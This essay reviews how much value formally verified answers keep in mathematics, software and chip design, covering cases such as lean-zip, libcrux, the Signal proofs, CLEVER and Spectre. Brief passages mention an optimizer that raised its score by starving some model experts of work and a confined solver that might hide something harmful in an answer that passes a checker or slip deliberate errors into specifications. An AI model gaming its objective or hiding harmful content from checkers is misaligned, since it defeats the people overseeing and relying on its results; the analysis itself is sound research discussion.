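Mathematics also has a requirement gap. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and that they lose value as a proxy when machines can generate them without it. As long as people wrote the proofs, proof and understanding mostly came together. Sanderson would like universities to give credit for "motivated explanations" as well as proofs. That would better serve the goal of understanding, but nobody has a fixed procedure for checking whether an explanation is motivated, so a closed formal question cannot require one.

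De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that people can share, understand and gain insight from, which rules out the Lean code. This seems too strong. The hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis hold whatever one calls the code. Someone who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true already has the full value of the result, though most of it is still to come for anyone who wanted to understand the primes better.

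### Older arguments about formal problems

Sceptics can also draw on older work about computing, design and planning. This work supports several claims, some of which are compatible with formal answers being very useful.

Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) opens *The Limits of Correctness* with a false alarm. In October 1960, radar signals reflected off the rising moon led the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, to report a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. Smith argues that a correctness proof would not have prevented this. Such a proof relates a program to a specification, which rests on a model that leaves out most of the world, including the moon. The proof does not establish how well the model matches the world. Krentsel and colleagues cite Smith when they deny that anyone can certify that the model gap is closed.

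Smith is right about what a proof can establish, but an answer may still be good even if nobody can certify it. How much harm an omission does depends on how people use the answer. At Thule, the omission could have led to war if the officers had not thought an attack unlikely. A bookkeeping program that goes wrong once a year may keep nearly all of its value. Krentsel and colleagues mention a parallel from economics, incomplete-contract theory, which starts from the fact that no contract can cover every contingency. People still do a great deal of business through contracts because they can renegotiate or go to court when something unforeseen happens. Formal answers should likewise keep most of their value where people can notice a failure in time and repair it.

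In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon argued that the world rarely presents people with well-structured problems. Roughly, these are problems with a definite test for a solution and a mechanical way to apply it. People have to put problems into this form themselves, and Simon believed that much of their effort goes into doing so and only a fraction into solving the result. An architect, for example, starts from a client's loose wishes and a budget, and remembers further requirements as the house takes shape.

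This is close to what Bob says about theorems, and it is plausible for design work in general. But the share of effort spent on solving can differ from the share of value that survives. If framing a problem takes nine months and solving it takes one, a perfect solver saves only a month, yet its answer may still give the client almost all the value. Simon described the architect as solving a series of small, well-structured problems, with new information changing the structure between them, and he thought computers could work the same way. They would need to draw on a large memory and the outside world as they went, which a solver of closed questions cannot do.

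Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber make the boldest claim in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They argue that "wicked" problems, such as poverty and street crime, have no definitive formulation because every description already points to a remedy. Someone who describes poverty as low income will look for ways to raise incomes, while someone who describes it as a lack of skills will look to training. Planners also have no rule for when to stop and no final test of whether they succeeded. Turning such a problem into a formal question can lose most of the value, because whoever writes the objective settles what the others were arguing about.

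Rittel and Webber limited this claim to wicked problems, which they contrast with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or finding the structure of an unknown chemical compound. A wicked problem can have tame parts. A council that cannot agree on the causes of poverty may still want to know exactly how many families would qualify under a proposed rule.

### Conditions that narrow the gaps

The distinction between wicked and tame problems is a rough version of the view that the answer depends on the problem. Krentsel and colleagues offer a finer one. They name four conditions, any of which makes the gaps easier to narrow:

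1. An authoritative document fixes the intent.
2. A stable formal interface bounds the part of the world that matters.
3. An existing implementation shows how the new one should behave.
4. People can learn a faithful model of the world from the available data.

An authoritative document helps with the requirement gap. A processor's instruction set, for example, can define what its programs should be able to observe, but most software has no document that complete. Krentsel and colleagues imagine an AI agent that has learned the usual way to delete files but not whether a deleted file should stay deleted after someone restores a backup. More examples of ordinary deletion would not settle this, so somebody with authority over the system has to decide.

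A formal interface narrows the model gap because the solver can ignore whatever lies behind it. Digital hardware has clocked states and precisely defined signals, although these leave out its physical behaviour, as with the adder. The gap narrows most in mathematics. When the task is only to check a proof within a formal system, nothing outside that system matters, so the gap effectively disappears. Krentsel and colleagues use this to temper the optimism of people like Wei, arguing that mathematics is a rare case and that AI's progress there does not show it will advance as quickly on problems in an open and changing world.

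When a program already exists, engineers can require a new one to behave like it. The old program contains many decisions about awkward cases that nobody wrote down, so speeding up a program is easier than writing one from scratch. But the engineers still have to state the requirement and check it on the right inputs. If no test stores a four-megabyte value, nobody knows what the new program does with one. The new program will also copy any faults the old one has.

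The fourth condition covers learned "world models", which developers train on video and interaction with real surroundings. An AI agent can practise inside such a model before it acts. Krentsel and colleagues point out that the work of checking then moves to comparing the learned model with reality. The data also tend to cover what people have already tried, while a strong solver may propose something quite different.

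The list is persuasive, but Krentsel and colleagues do not measure how much each condition helps, and they warn against mistaking progress on one gap for the closure of another. The list is mainly useful for making predictions. Chip verification can meet the first three conditions, so most of the value should survive there. Protein structure prediction meets the fourth because of decades of laboratory data. Drug design has plenty of data about molecules but no formal interface to a patient, and most policy disputes meet none of the four. If much of the value survived in policy, or little of it in chip verification, that would count against the conditional view.

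### Where the views part

One disagreement is whether people can write down what they want and check that they have done so. This can be tested by measuring how often they reject an answer that has passed the formal test. Optimists expect careful writing and a few rounds of questions to bring rejections close to zero in most fields, while sceptics expect people to keep finding new objections however much they write. On the conditional view, rejections would be few where an authoritative document or an existing implementation settles the intent, and many elsewhere. A solver confined to closed questions is at a disadvantage because it cannot read requirements in the light of knowledge about the world. Krentsel and colleagues think that human experts do read them this way, and so would probably have rejected the fast key-value store.

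People also disagree about whether a specification stays reliable under heavy search. An environment model may be accurate for the designs that engineers normally consider but wrong for the extreme ones that a powerful optimizer finds. Requirements can fail in the same way. Krentsel and colleagues describe an optimizer that was supposed to spread work evenly among the specialized parts of an AI model, called experts, but improved its score by sending some experts no work at all. Researchers can settle the disagreement by testing the highest-scoring answers in the real world as the search grows stronger. Real results that keep rising with the score would support the optimists, while results that level off or fall would support the sceptics. On the conditional view, results should hold up only while the search stays within what the interface or the data cover.

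AI has suddenly made proofs and many other formal answers much easier to produce, so people can now see how this affects whole projects. If working products arrive much sooner, formal solving was the bottleneck. If the delay moves to specifications, experiments and approvals, Simon and Yudkowsky were right about where the effort goes. An early hint in their favour comes from number theory, where Yates thinks that producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck, while understanding the new proofs clearly is. If the answer depends on the problem, the delay should move in some fields and shrink in others. A project with a finished specification and a large proof still to write, like seL4, should gain the most.

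The last disagreement is about whether leaving out the world makes the solver safe enough. The answer determines how much value must survive for the confinement to be worthwhile, but not how much does survive. If a confined solver turned out to be far less able to deceive or harm people, a modest share of the value might be enough, which would help the optimists. If it could work out a good deal about people from the questions, or hide something harmful in a long answer that passes the checker, then Bob's complaint would apply, and people would have given up much of the usefulness for little protection. On the conditional view, the tradeoff is best for questions with short answers that people can use without having to trust the solver.

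## Software and mathematics: whether the statement proved is the statement meant

Formally verified software is a good test of whether people can write down what they want. Users and attackers keep looking for faults after the proof is complete, and the faults they find show what the proof did not cover.

### Attacking a verified compression program

By April 2026, ten AI agents working on their own had written lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and had proved it correct in Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on it. One of the main theorems covers every file smaller than a gigabyte and every compression level:

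decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The lean-zip theorem says that anyone who compresses a file and then decompresses it gets the original back. On its own, the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program that returned its input unchanged both times would satisfy it. It also applies only to files that lean-zip has compressed, so it doesn't cover the malformed file an attacker would send.

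The blogger gave Claude a copy of the program without its theorems, its documentation or its optional link to the original C library. Claude might have given up early if told that the code came with proofs. It attacked the program mainly by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. It set up 16 fuzzers against six parts of the program, including the ZIP extractor and the gzip decompressor, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib. Over about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times while other tools checked for memory errors.

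Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but found two other flaws. One was in the parser that reads ZIP archives, which uses the size stated in a file's header without checking it. A 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes makes the program request more memory than the computer has and crash. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by comparing the header with the file's real size. Nobody had proved anything about the parser because nobody had written a requirement for it.

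The more serious flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every Lean program depends. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, and the computer calculates that sum modulo 2⁶⁴, just as the 8-bit adder works modulo 256. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and then reads the file into them, overwriting the memory beyond. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this flaw. The parser flaw was a requirement gap, but this one was a model gap, because the proofs assume that the runtime works.

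The absence of memory errors is impressive, but the theorem may explain little of it. Claude attributed it to Lean's type system, which would also protect a Lean program with no theorems. The tools looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, while the theorem rules out a decompressed file that differs from the original.

### Faults outside the proof

An older study makes a better comparison because it tested verified and ordinary compilers side by side. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues gave randomly generated programs to several C compilers, including CompCert, whose main stages have a correctness proof. As kirancodes.me recounts, they found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes. All the other compilers they tested had bugs in the corresponding stages. They also found a fault in CompCert's model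 of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that each run on several computers. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Some of the bugs could crash servers or give users wrong results, so a small amount of unverified code could undo much of the benefit of verification.

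Sometimes the missing requirement concerns the very thing people care about. In 2005, researchers proved that the four-message handshake a device uses to join a protected Wi-Fi network keeps the encryption key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Vanhoef and Piessens described KRACK, an attack that lets an eavesdropper read messages without violating either guarantee.

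A device installs the new key when it receives the third message of the handshake, and then replies with the fourth. If an attacker blocks the fourth message, the access point sends the third one again. Many devices responded by installing the same key a second time and resetting their packet counter. The device encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the counter, so after a reset it uses the same stream K for two different packets, P₁ and P₂. Writing ⊕ for the operation that combines them, an eavesdropper can calculate

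(P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

K drops out, and someone who can guess one packet can read the other. The theorem was still true, but it guaranteed only that the key was secret, not the messages people wanted to protect. Its model also left out key installation. Manufacturers could repair this with a software update that made devices install each key only once. That is a good outcome for a requirement gap, though nobody published the problem for twelve years.

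### The dispute over libcrux

A proof can also lose value when users misjudge how much of a product it covers. This was the subject of a public argument in 2026 over libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library. The main critic was Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, who calls Cryspen "CE Labs" in his writings.

Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* starts with a bug that Filippo Valsorda reported in November 2025. Given the same seed, libcrux produced different public keys and signatures on two types of computer. The fault was in unverified code that replaced a processor instruction on machines that lacked it. Symbolic Software complained that Cryspen had fixed the bug without announcing it, while advertising "the highest level of assurance".

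The firm added five findings of its own. One was a 32-bit message counter in a related library, hpke-rs. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter would return to zero and the library would start reusing values that should be unique, which is the mistake KRACK exploits. Another was a missing check for an all-zero shared secret. The relevant standard explicitly requires this check.

Cryspen's co-founder, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He argued that a proof covers only the modules to which it applies, that Cryspen documents which modules are verified, and that libcrux is still a pre-release version. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He also described HACL*, an older library used by Firefox and Linux, which contains 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers had twice found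 errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of unverified code that connect the library to particular platforms.

Symbolic Software then looked for faults in the verified part of libcrux. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports three, two of them in the specification of ML-KEM, a method for exchanging keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. One concerns a step that expands a d-bit number y back to a larger range. The official standard multiplies y by 3329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before it divides and discards the remainder:

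⌊(3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. That constant belongs to the reverse operation, which divides by 3329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the correct answer is 0, but the specification gives 832. (Symbolic Software overstates the error slightly when it says the two formulas disagree on every input the standard allows. When d = 11, both turn 0 into 0.)

The program itself used the right formula. The mistake survived because Cryspen's build system accepted the proof connecting this code to its specification without checking it, although a status file listed the proof as complete. Symbolic Software argues that a finished proof would only have shown that the program met a wrong definition, but no such proof was possible, because the program and the definition give different outputs. Trying to check the proof would have exposed the error, so the evaluation gap hid a requirement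 gap.

In a longer paper, *Verification Theatre* (2026), Kobeissi counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in part of the Signal messaging system. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but thought Amazon managed them better by documenting more clearly and running the proofs automatically.

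By Kobeissi's own count, none of the thirteen was a wrong output from a function with a completed and checked proof, which supports Bhargavan on the technical point. Kobeissi has the better case about what users could reasonably have believed, since they couldn't easily tell that some of the proofs were unchecked. The company has conceded part of this. Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post that sides strongly with Kobeissi.

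### Proofs of whole products

When proofs take less work, they can cover more of the surrounding code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that people had missed for years.

Google DeepMind went further with the Signal protocol in November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that proved properties of Signal's own library, including that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. They run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust: the specifications and a model of how the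 processor behaves.

The project took four weeks. In *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, Schneier (2026) quotes DeepMind's statement that human experts reviewed every specification. A commenter on that post asked who would read six million lines, estimating about 10,000 lines to a paperback. Lean checks the proofs, so people need to read only the trusted part, but by the commenter's measure that part would still fill two and a half paperbacks.

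The researchers also ran their system on older versions of Signal with known flaws, and it could not verify them. This is good evidence that the specifications exclude at least those mistakes, though the researchers already knew about them. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab.io, 2026) reports that the proof left out group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks (which use clues such as timing). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the verified program was a small harness for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. Two commenters on Schneier's post pointed out that private conversations also require a phone that doesn't leak them.

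All these results depend on the proof checker. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that even Lean's checker turned out to be unsound in July 2026, when it accepted proofs of false statements until its developers repaired it.

### A wrong exponent

Pure mathematics has almost no model gap, but people can still prove something other than what they meant.

*A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an example from January, when Terence Tao was helping to run a project to formalize results about prime numbers. One task was to prove an inequality containing the term n^(3/2). An AI coding assistant had translated the inequality from ordinary mathematical notation into Lean, and Google's AlphaProof then proved the Lean version very quickly.

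The Lean translation used whole-number division, which discards the remainder, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n¹. For n = 10,000, the term should have been 1,000,000, but in the formal statement it was 10,000. Lean accepted the statement because it was meaningful, and Tao, who had checked it too quickly, thought it "looked" right. Another participant noticed the error, and Tao removed the proof and opened a new task for the correct inequality.

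Tao thinks a human formalizer might have noticed that the statement was suspiciously easy to prove or oddly worded. He still considers the AI tools a clear net benefit and the mistake a minor delay. The project needed the inequality for a later step, and somebody working on that step would have found the mistake. People can find and fix errors in intermediate results this way as long as the final theorem is stated correctly.

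No later step in the proof will expose a mistake in how the final theorem was stated. For a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, many experts will compare the formal statement with the original, but obscure problems get less attention. The website Left to Solve invites people to point AI agents at 45,232 open problems, and news reports in early December credited it with 2,616 solutions. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that thousands of machine-accepted submissions need further review and that many answer the wrong question. If so, the site's bottleneck is now working out what its contributors have proved.

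A machine-checked proof can establish the right theorem without supporting the written argument that goes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on fluid flow does not correspond to the proof in prose. An AI that has to produce something Lean accepts can change the argument along the way. A correctly stated theorem is still proved, since any valid proof is enough. But mathematicians who want to learn from the prose or reuse its steps cannot assume that Lean has checked the version they are reading.

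Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. So no translator can be guaranteed to be right about every text, but finding out how often translators go wrong on the texts people actually write still requires counting their errors.

### Eighty flawed specifications out of 161

CLEVER, a Lean benchmark from 2025, has 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification. An AI system reads the description, writes its own specification and proves that it is equivalent to the reference. The system then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification.

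In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited the benchmark with three AI systems and found errors in 80 of the 161 references. In 48 of these, the error came from how the author had used Lean. The most common such error, found in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". Suppose a function must return the largest entry of a list if the list has any entries. A specification that instead requires the list to have entries *and* the result to be the largest one cannot be satisfied when the list is empty. In another 12 problems, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently from what the author expected. Misreading the English description caused 21 errors.

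Defects elsewhere in the benchmark made four problems impossible, including one whose reference was also flawed. Two of the four required settling open conjectures, one of them the Collatz conjecture. In 13 other problems, the reference was acceptable but so was another reading, and an AI system that chose that reading got no credit.

AI systems flagged the specifications, and they might have called one wrong whenever they read the description differently. Sosso and colleagues therefore sent all the findings to CLEVER's creators, who reviewed each one individually and accepted them all. That makes the count much more credible, although the reviewers were looking at arguments the AI had prepared.

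The proofs exposed only about half of the flawed references. In most of the other cases, the AI systems wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed reference. This happened more often when the error made the specification too weak, because a weak requirement is easy to meet. Another group had earlier run automated tests on the specifications and flagged only 18 of the 161 entries. So neither a successful proof nor a clean test result was good evidence that a specification was right.

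People wrote these references, so the audit also gives reason to doubt that the requirement gap appears mainly when an AI does the translation. Claude found errors in 10 of the specifications it wrote in its first attempt at all 161 problems, and in only 2 from a later attempt with more guidance.

### How well AI writes specifications and verified code

Success rates depend greatly on how much of the problem people have already formalized. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) tested the later stages, generating a program and a proof from a formal specification, which they call vericoding. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages, and off-the-shelf AI models succeeded on 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Dafny uses an automatic solver to fill in many proof steps, while Lean leaves more of them to the author.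 The problems also differed between languages, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Adding a description in ordinary language made little difference, as one would expect if the specification already contained everything the model needed.

Starting from English was much harder in 2025. CLEVER tested AI models on the whole task, and the best solved 1 of 161 problems, with a ten-minute limit. In 2026, Claude solved 59 under the same standard, though with better tools and more time. Sosso and colleagues argue that this understates what the systems can do, because half of the reference specifications are wrong. When Claude could use its own specification, it produced a defensible specification, a working program and a valid proof for 151 of the 157 problems that were possible. Claude itself judged which specifications were defensible, and the researchers inspected its reasoning.

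These functions are small, often only a few lines of code. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library that experienced maintainers announced in November, is a bigger test. AI models wrote its assembly code and proofs for six processor families. They also wrote the specifications, which people then reviewed by hand. The maintainers have "complete confidence" in the assembly code, but only if the specifications are correct. A reviewer who misses an honest mistake in a specification could also miss a deliberate one, which is a separate worry for AI safety.

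For people who use these tools, the work is moving towards statements and definitions. Succinct estimates in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that formalizing a cryptography paper with AI took one to two times as many human hours as writing the paper, compared with about ten times in the past. Most of the remaining human work went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. Simon would have predicted this, but the company also got a proof that would probably have taken too much work before.

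### Testing a specification

Lahiri (2026) explains in *Intent Formalization* why specifications are difficult to test. Someone might ask for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. Either interpretation is easy to formalize, but only the user knows which one is right.

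The simplest remedy is to show the user examples. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which outputs are correct. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-generated programs they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. A few well-chosen examples can reveal much of what a user meant but did not state, at least for small functions.

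Examples can also come from an official standard. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a Lean specification that people can run as a program to compare its outputs with published test values. The same method would have caught the mistake in libcrux once someone ran the specification on zero and got 832.

Correct examples cannot show that a specification is too weak, because a weak specification accepts them too. Testers therefore alter the outputs and check whether the specification rejects them. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. Tests with altered outputs exposed the problem, and the fix was to require that every common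 element also appear in the result.

Many AI-written specifications have failed this sort of test. Dai and colleagues cite a study of GPT-5 in which only 39.5% of the specifications that accepted every correct program also rejected every deliberately broken version.

Another method is to have an AI translate the same description twice and compare the results. This works badly if the AI makes the same mistake both times. In the example of the falling list, the most common of 30 translations was wrong, so a majority vote would have chosen it. Dai and colleagues try to prevent repeated mistakes by constructing two formal languages for each task, so that a correct specification must be structured differently in each. They accept a specification only when a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. On two sets of programming problems, the accepted specifications that allowed all the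 correct outputs rejected 98.6% and 96.2% of faulty programs. The figures for the best competing method were 92.8% and 78.3%.

Comparing translations helps catch slips, and disagreements can show that the original description was ambiguous. But both translations start from the same description. If it never mentions ZIP files with false headers, two careful translations could agree and still leave the parser open to attack.

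### How much of the value survived

Most of the value seems to survive for a well-defined component with a public standard, such as an encryption algorithm. The best long-term evidence is HACL*, which has had two known specification errors in nine years, although that figure comes from one of its developers. The comparison of compilers also supports this. For an entire product, the share is lower and much harder to estimate, because one mistake in a parser or a wrapper can cancel the benefit of thousands of verified lines. In mathematics, a theorem keeps its full value as a theorem if it is stated correctly, but a misstated one may be worth nothing to the person who asked.

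Bug counts are only a rough guide to the share of value that survives, because some bugs do much more harm than others. Better evidence would come from tracking verified libraries and ordinary ones that do the same job over several years, and comparing the harm from all their faults, including those in unverified wrappers. The Signal proof would be a good place to start, since its developers have published the specifications and others can now look for attacks they allow.

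Finding out how well AI captures intent would require larger tasks than CLEVER's. Researchers could show people AI-written specifications for complete programs they had requested, and record how many specifications those people reject after using the verified programs for some months. For mathematics, a random sample of Left to Solve's accepted submissions would be enough to start with. Experts could compare each formal statement with the original problem, and the fraction that differ would directly measure the requirement gap.

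## Chip verification: the most favourable case

Chip design is the field outside mathematics where formal questions are most likely to keep most of their value. Chip engineers often have three of the conditions that Krentsel and colleagues list for narrow gaps: an authoritative document, a stable formal interface and an earlier design to compare with.

For a processor, the specification is the instruction set, which programs rely on and which defines what each instruction does to memory and to the registers, the small storage slots inside the processor. The clock also makes verification easier, because a digital chip changes its stored values only when the clock ticks. A design with n bits of storage therefore has at most 2ⁿ states, so a claim about all of them is a finite question.

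Chipmakers also have a strong reason to pay for proofs. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but a logic error in a finished chip may force the manufacturer to make a new version, which is expensive and can delay the product by months.

### Two kinds of question

Equivalence checking asks whether two designs compute the same function. Engineers first describe a circuit in a language that resembles a programming language. Software turns the description into a network of logic gates, then rearranges the gates to make the circuit faster or smaller. After each step, the engineers want to know that the function is still the same. For two circuits f and g without storage, the checker looks for an input x such that

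f(x) ≠ g(x)

If the checker finds an input on which the two circuits disagree, it gives the engineers that input. If it proves that there is none, either circuit can replace the other. For example, one 8-bit adder might pass carries along one position at a time while another works them out in parallel. When the circuits have storage, the checker usually pairs each stored bit in one design with a stored bit in the other, then compares the logic that computes their next values.

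Equivalence checking has almost no requirement gap, because "the same function as before" is all that anyone wants from the step.

Property checking asks whether a stated assertion holds in every state that the design can reach. Kumar, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Saarthi for AGI*, give a small example. One part of a chip raises a signal called req to request something, and another part raises ack to acknowledge it. The requirement in English is that if req is high, ack must be high within two clock cycles unless error is high. In SystemVerilog, a standard language for describing and checking chips, this becomes:

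```
assert property (@(posedge clk) req |-> (error or ##[1:2] ack));
```

The tool evaluates this at every rising edge of the clock. `|->` means whenever the left side holds, the right side must too, and `##[1:2] ack` means ack is high one or two cycles later.

The simplest checker starts with the states the chip can be in after a reset, adds every state the chip can reach in one more cycle, and repeats until no new states appear. If it finds a violation, it gives the engineers the sequence of steps that led there. But 300 bits of storage allow about 10⁹⁰ states, far too many to list. Practical tools therefore represent huge sets of states with formulas, or rely on an invariant, a condition that holds after reset, remains true after every clock cycle and implies the assertion.

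A proof of the assertion about req and ack would leave many questions about the design unanswered. A circuit that always keeps ack high satisfies the assertion, and so does one in which req can never go high. The formula allows ack to be missing only if error is high in the same cycle as req. A design that reports the error one cycle later would fail, and the English sentence doesn't make clear whether it should.

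### From the division bug to the Core i7

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes got divisions wrong. The chip used a lookup table to work out each quotient a piece at a time, and five entries that should have been 2 were 0. The chip calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that the error would affect about one random division in nine billion. This did not reassure customers, and Intel eventually offered a new chip to anyone who asked. The replacements cost Intel $475 million.

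Everybody agreed on what division means, so this was an evaluation gap. Intel's tests had missed the five faulty entries, but an attempt to prove that the circuit divides correctly would have failed because of them. More testing is a poor substitute for proof, since an instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs.

Intel first made a concerted effort to verify floating-point circuits formally with its next major design, the Pentium Pro. By the time of the Core i7, it was using proofs in place of much of the testing for a large part of the processor, the execution cluster. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes the results. The cluster does the computing for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps into which a processor breaks its instructions. Normally, engineers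 would list all the interesting scenarios they could think of and run random inputs until they had covered most of them. The team dropped this kind of testing entirely for the cluster, though it still used simulation for early checks and as a backup when proofs were late. The verification took about 20 person-years, and the team was perhaps slightly larger than a testing team would have been.

For each microinstruction, the engineers proved a statement of roughly this form:

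assumptions about the circuit and its surroundings ⇒ result = spec(source data)

This resembles Jackson's M, S ⊢ R, and as with his lift, the proof is worth little if the assumptions are wrong. The team therefore turned every assumption about the surroundings into an automatic check that ran during simulations of the whole chip. These checks led to many corrections, but they could cover only a little of the chip's behaviour, because the simulator ran at two or three cycles per second and the finished processor at 2.66 billion. One machine would need roughly 30 to 40 years to simulate one second of the processor's operation.

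Three of the cluster's bugs reached silicon, the lowest number for any cluster in the processor. The proofs also missed two others, which full-chip testing caught before manufacture. Kaivola and colleagues attribute two of the five misses to unfinished proofs and the other three to incorrect specifications. One specification wrongly treated a condition as irrelevant. In another case, the cluster followed its protocol for communicating with the memory cluster, but the protocol itself made the processor report the wrong kind of fault. In the third, the circuit and the specification had both inherited material from an earlier project and lacked the same intended change, so they matched even though both were wrong.

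This is good evidence that most of the value can survive. But execution units are unusually well suited to proof, and Intel had spent years developing methods for them, so the comparison with other clusters is not controlled. The team also found that the instruction set did not fully specify what the chip was meant to do. The manuals left some results undefined, but the new chip often had to match older processors in those cases to stay compatible.

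*End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (2016) reports that ARM also used formal methods to check eight processor designs against their instruction set. The checks found bugs in all eight that would have been hard to find by simulation.

### Spectre and the missing requirement

Spectre, an attack disclosed in January 2018, exploits processor behaviour that instruction sets left unspecified. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. Suppose a program checks that x is a valid position in a list before it reads that entry. Fetching the list's length from memory is slow, so the processor guesses that x is valid and reads the entry without waiting. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, and the registers and memory hold what the instruction set requires.

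An attacker can choose an invalid x that makes the processor read a secret byte during the guess. The next instruction uses that byte to pick an entry in a second table, and the processor copies the entry into its cache, a small and fast memory. The copy stays there after the processor discards everything else. The attacker then times a read of each of the 256 possible entries, and the fastest one reveals the byte.

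An instruction set normally specifies the results of a program, not how long each step takes. A processor could therefore have a complete proof of correctness and still leak passwords. The Core i7's execution cluster included the unit that detects wrong guesses about branches, and the Spectre attack works even when that unit functions correctly. Intel later listed the first Core i7 processors as affected.

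As with the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi, the missing requirement was secrecy. Spectre was harder to repair because nobody can rewire a chip that is already in a computer. Manufacturers and software companies had to work around it, and some of the fixes made computers slower.

Researchers have since proposed contracts that also state what a processor may reveal through its timing, so engineers can now include such leaks in formal questions. But someone had to notice the danger first. Until then, a stronger solver would not have helped and might have made things worse. If engineers had used one to find the fastest processor that satisfies the instruction set, the resulting design would probably have relied even more on guessing.

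### Why whole chips still need redesigning

Intel's results concern one part of one processor. For whole chips, the most widely cited figures come from a survey that Siemens, which sells verification tools, runs with Wilson Research Group. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), published on Siemens' training site, covers 320 people who worked on chips whose circuits are fixed at the factory and 284 who worked on FPGAs, which customers can reconfigure. Of the 320, only 5% reported first-silicon success, meaning that the chip needed no redesign before production, down from 14.4% in 2024.

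In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), chief verification scientist Harry Foster writes that logic and functional errors are still a major cause of redesigns. Respondents also reported problems with firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. Foster stresses that the study does not establish why the success rate fell, but his interpretation is that chips now depend more on software and on interactions between parts. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a product can fail in real use even if every block is correct and every formal property passes. Some of the interactions responsible may not appear in any specification until engineers first run the chip.

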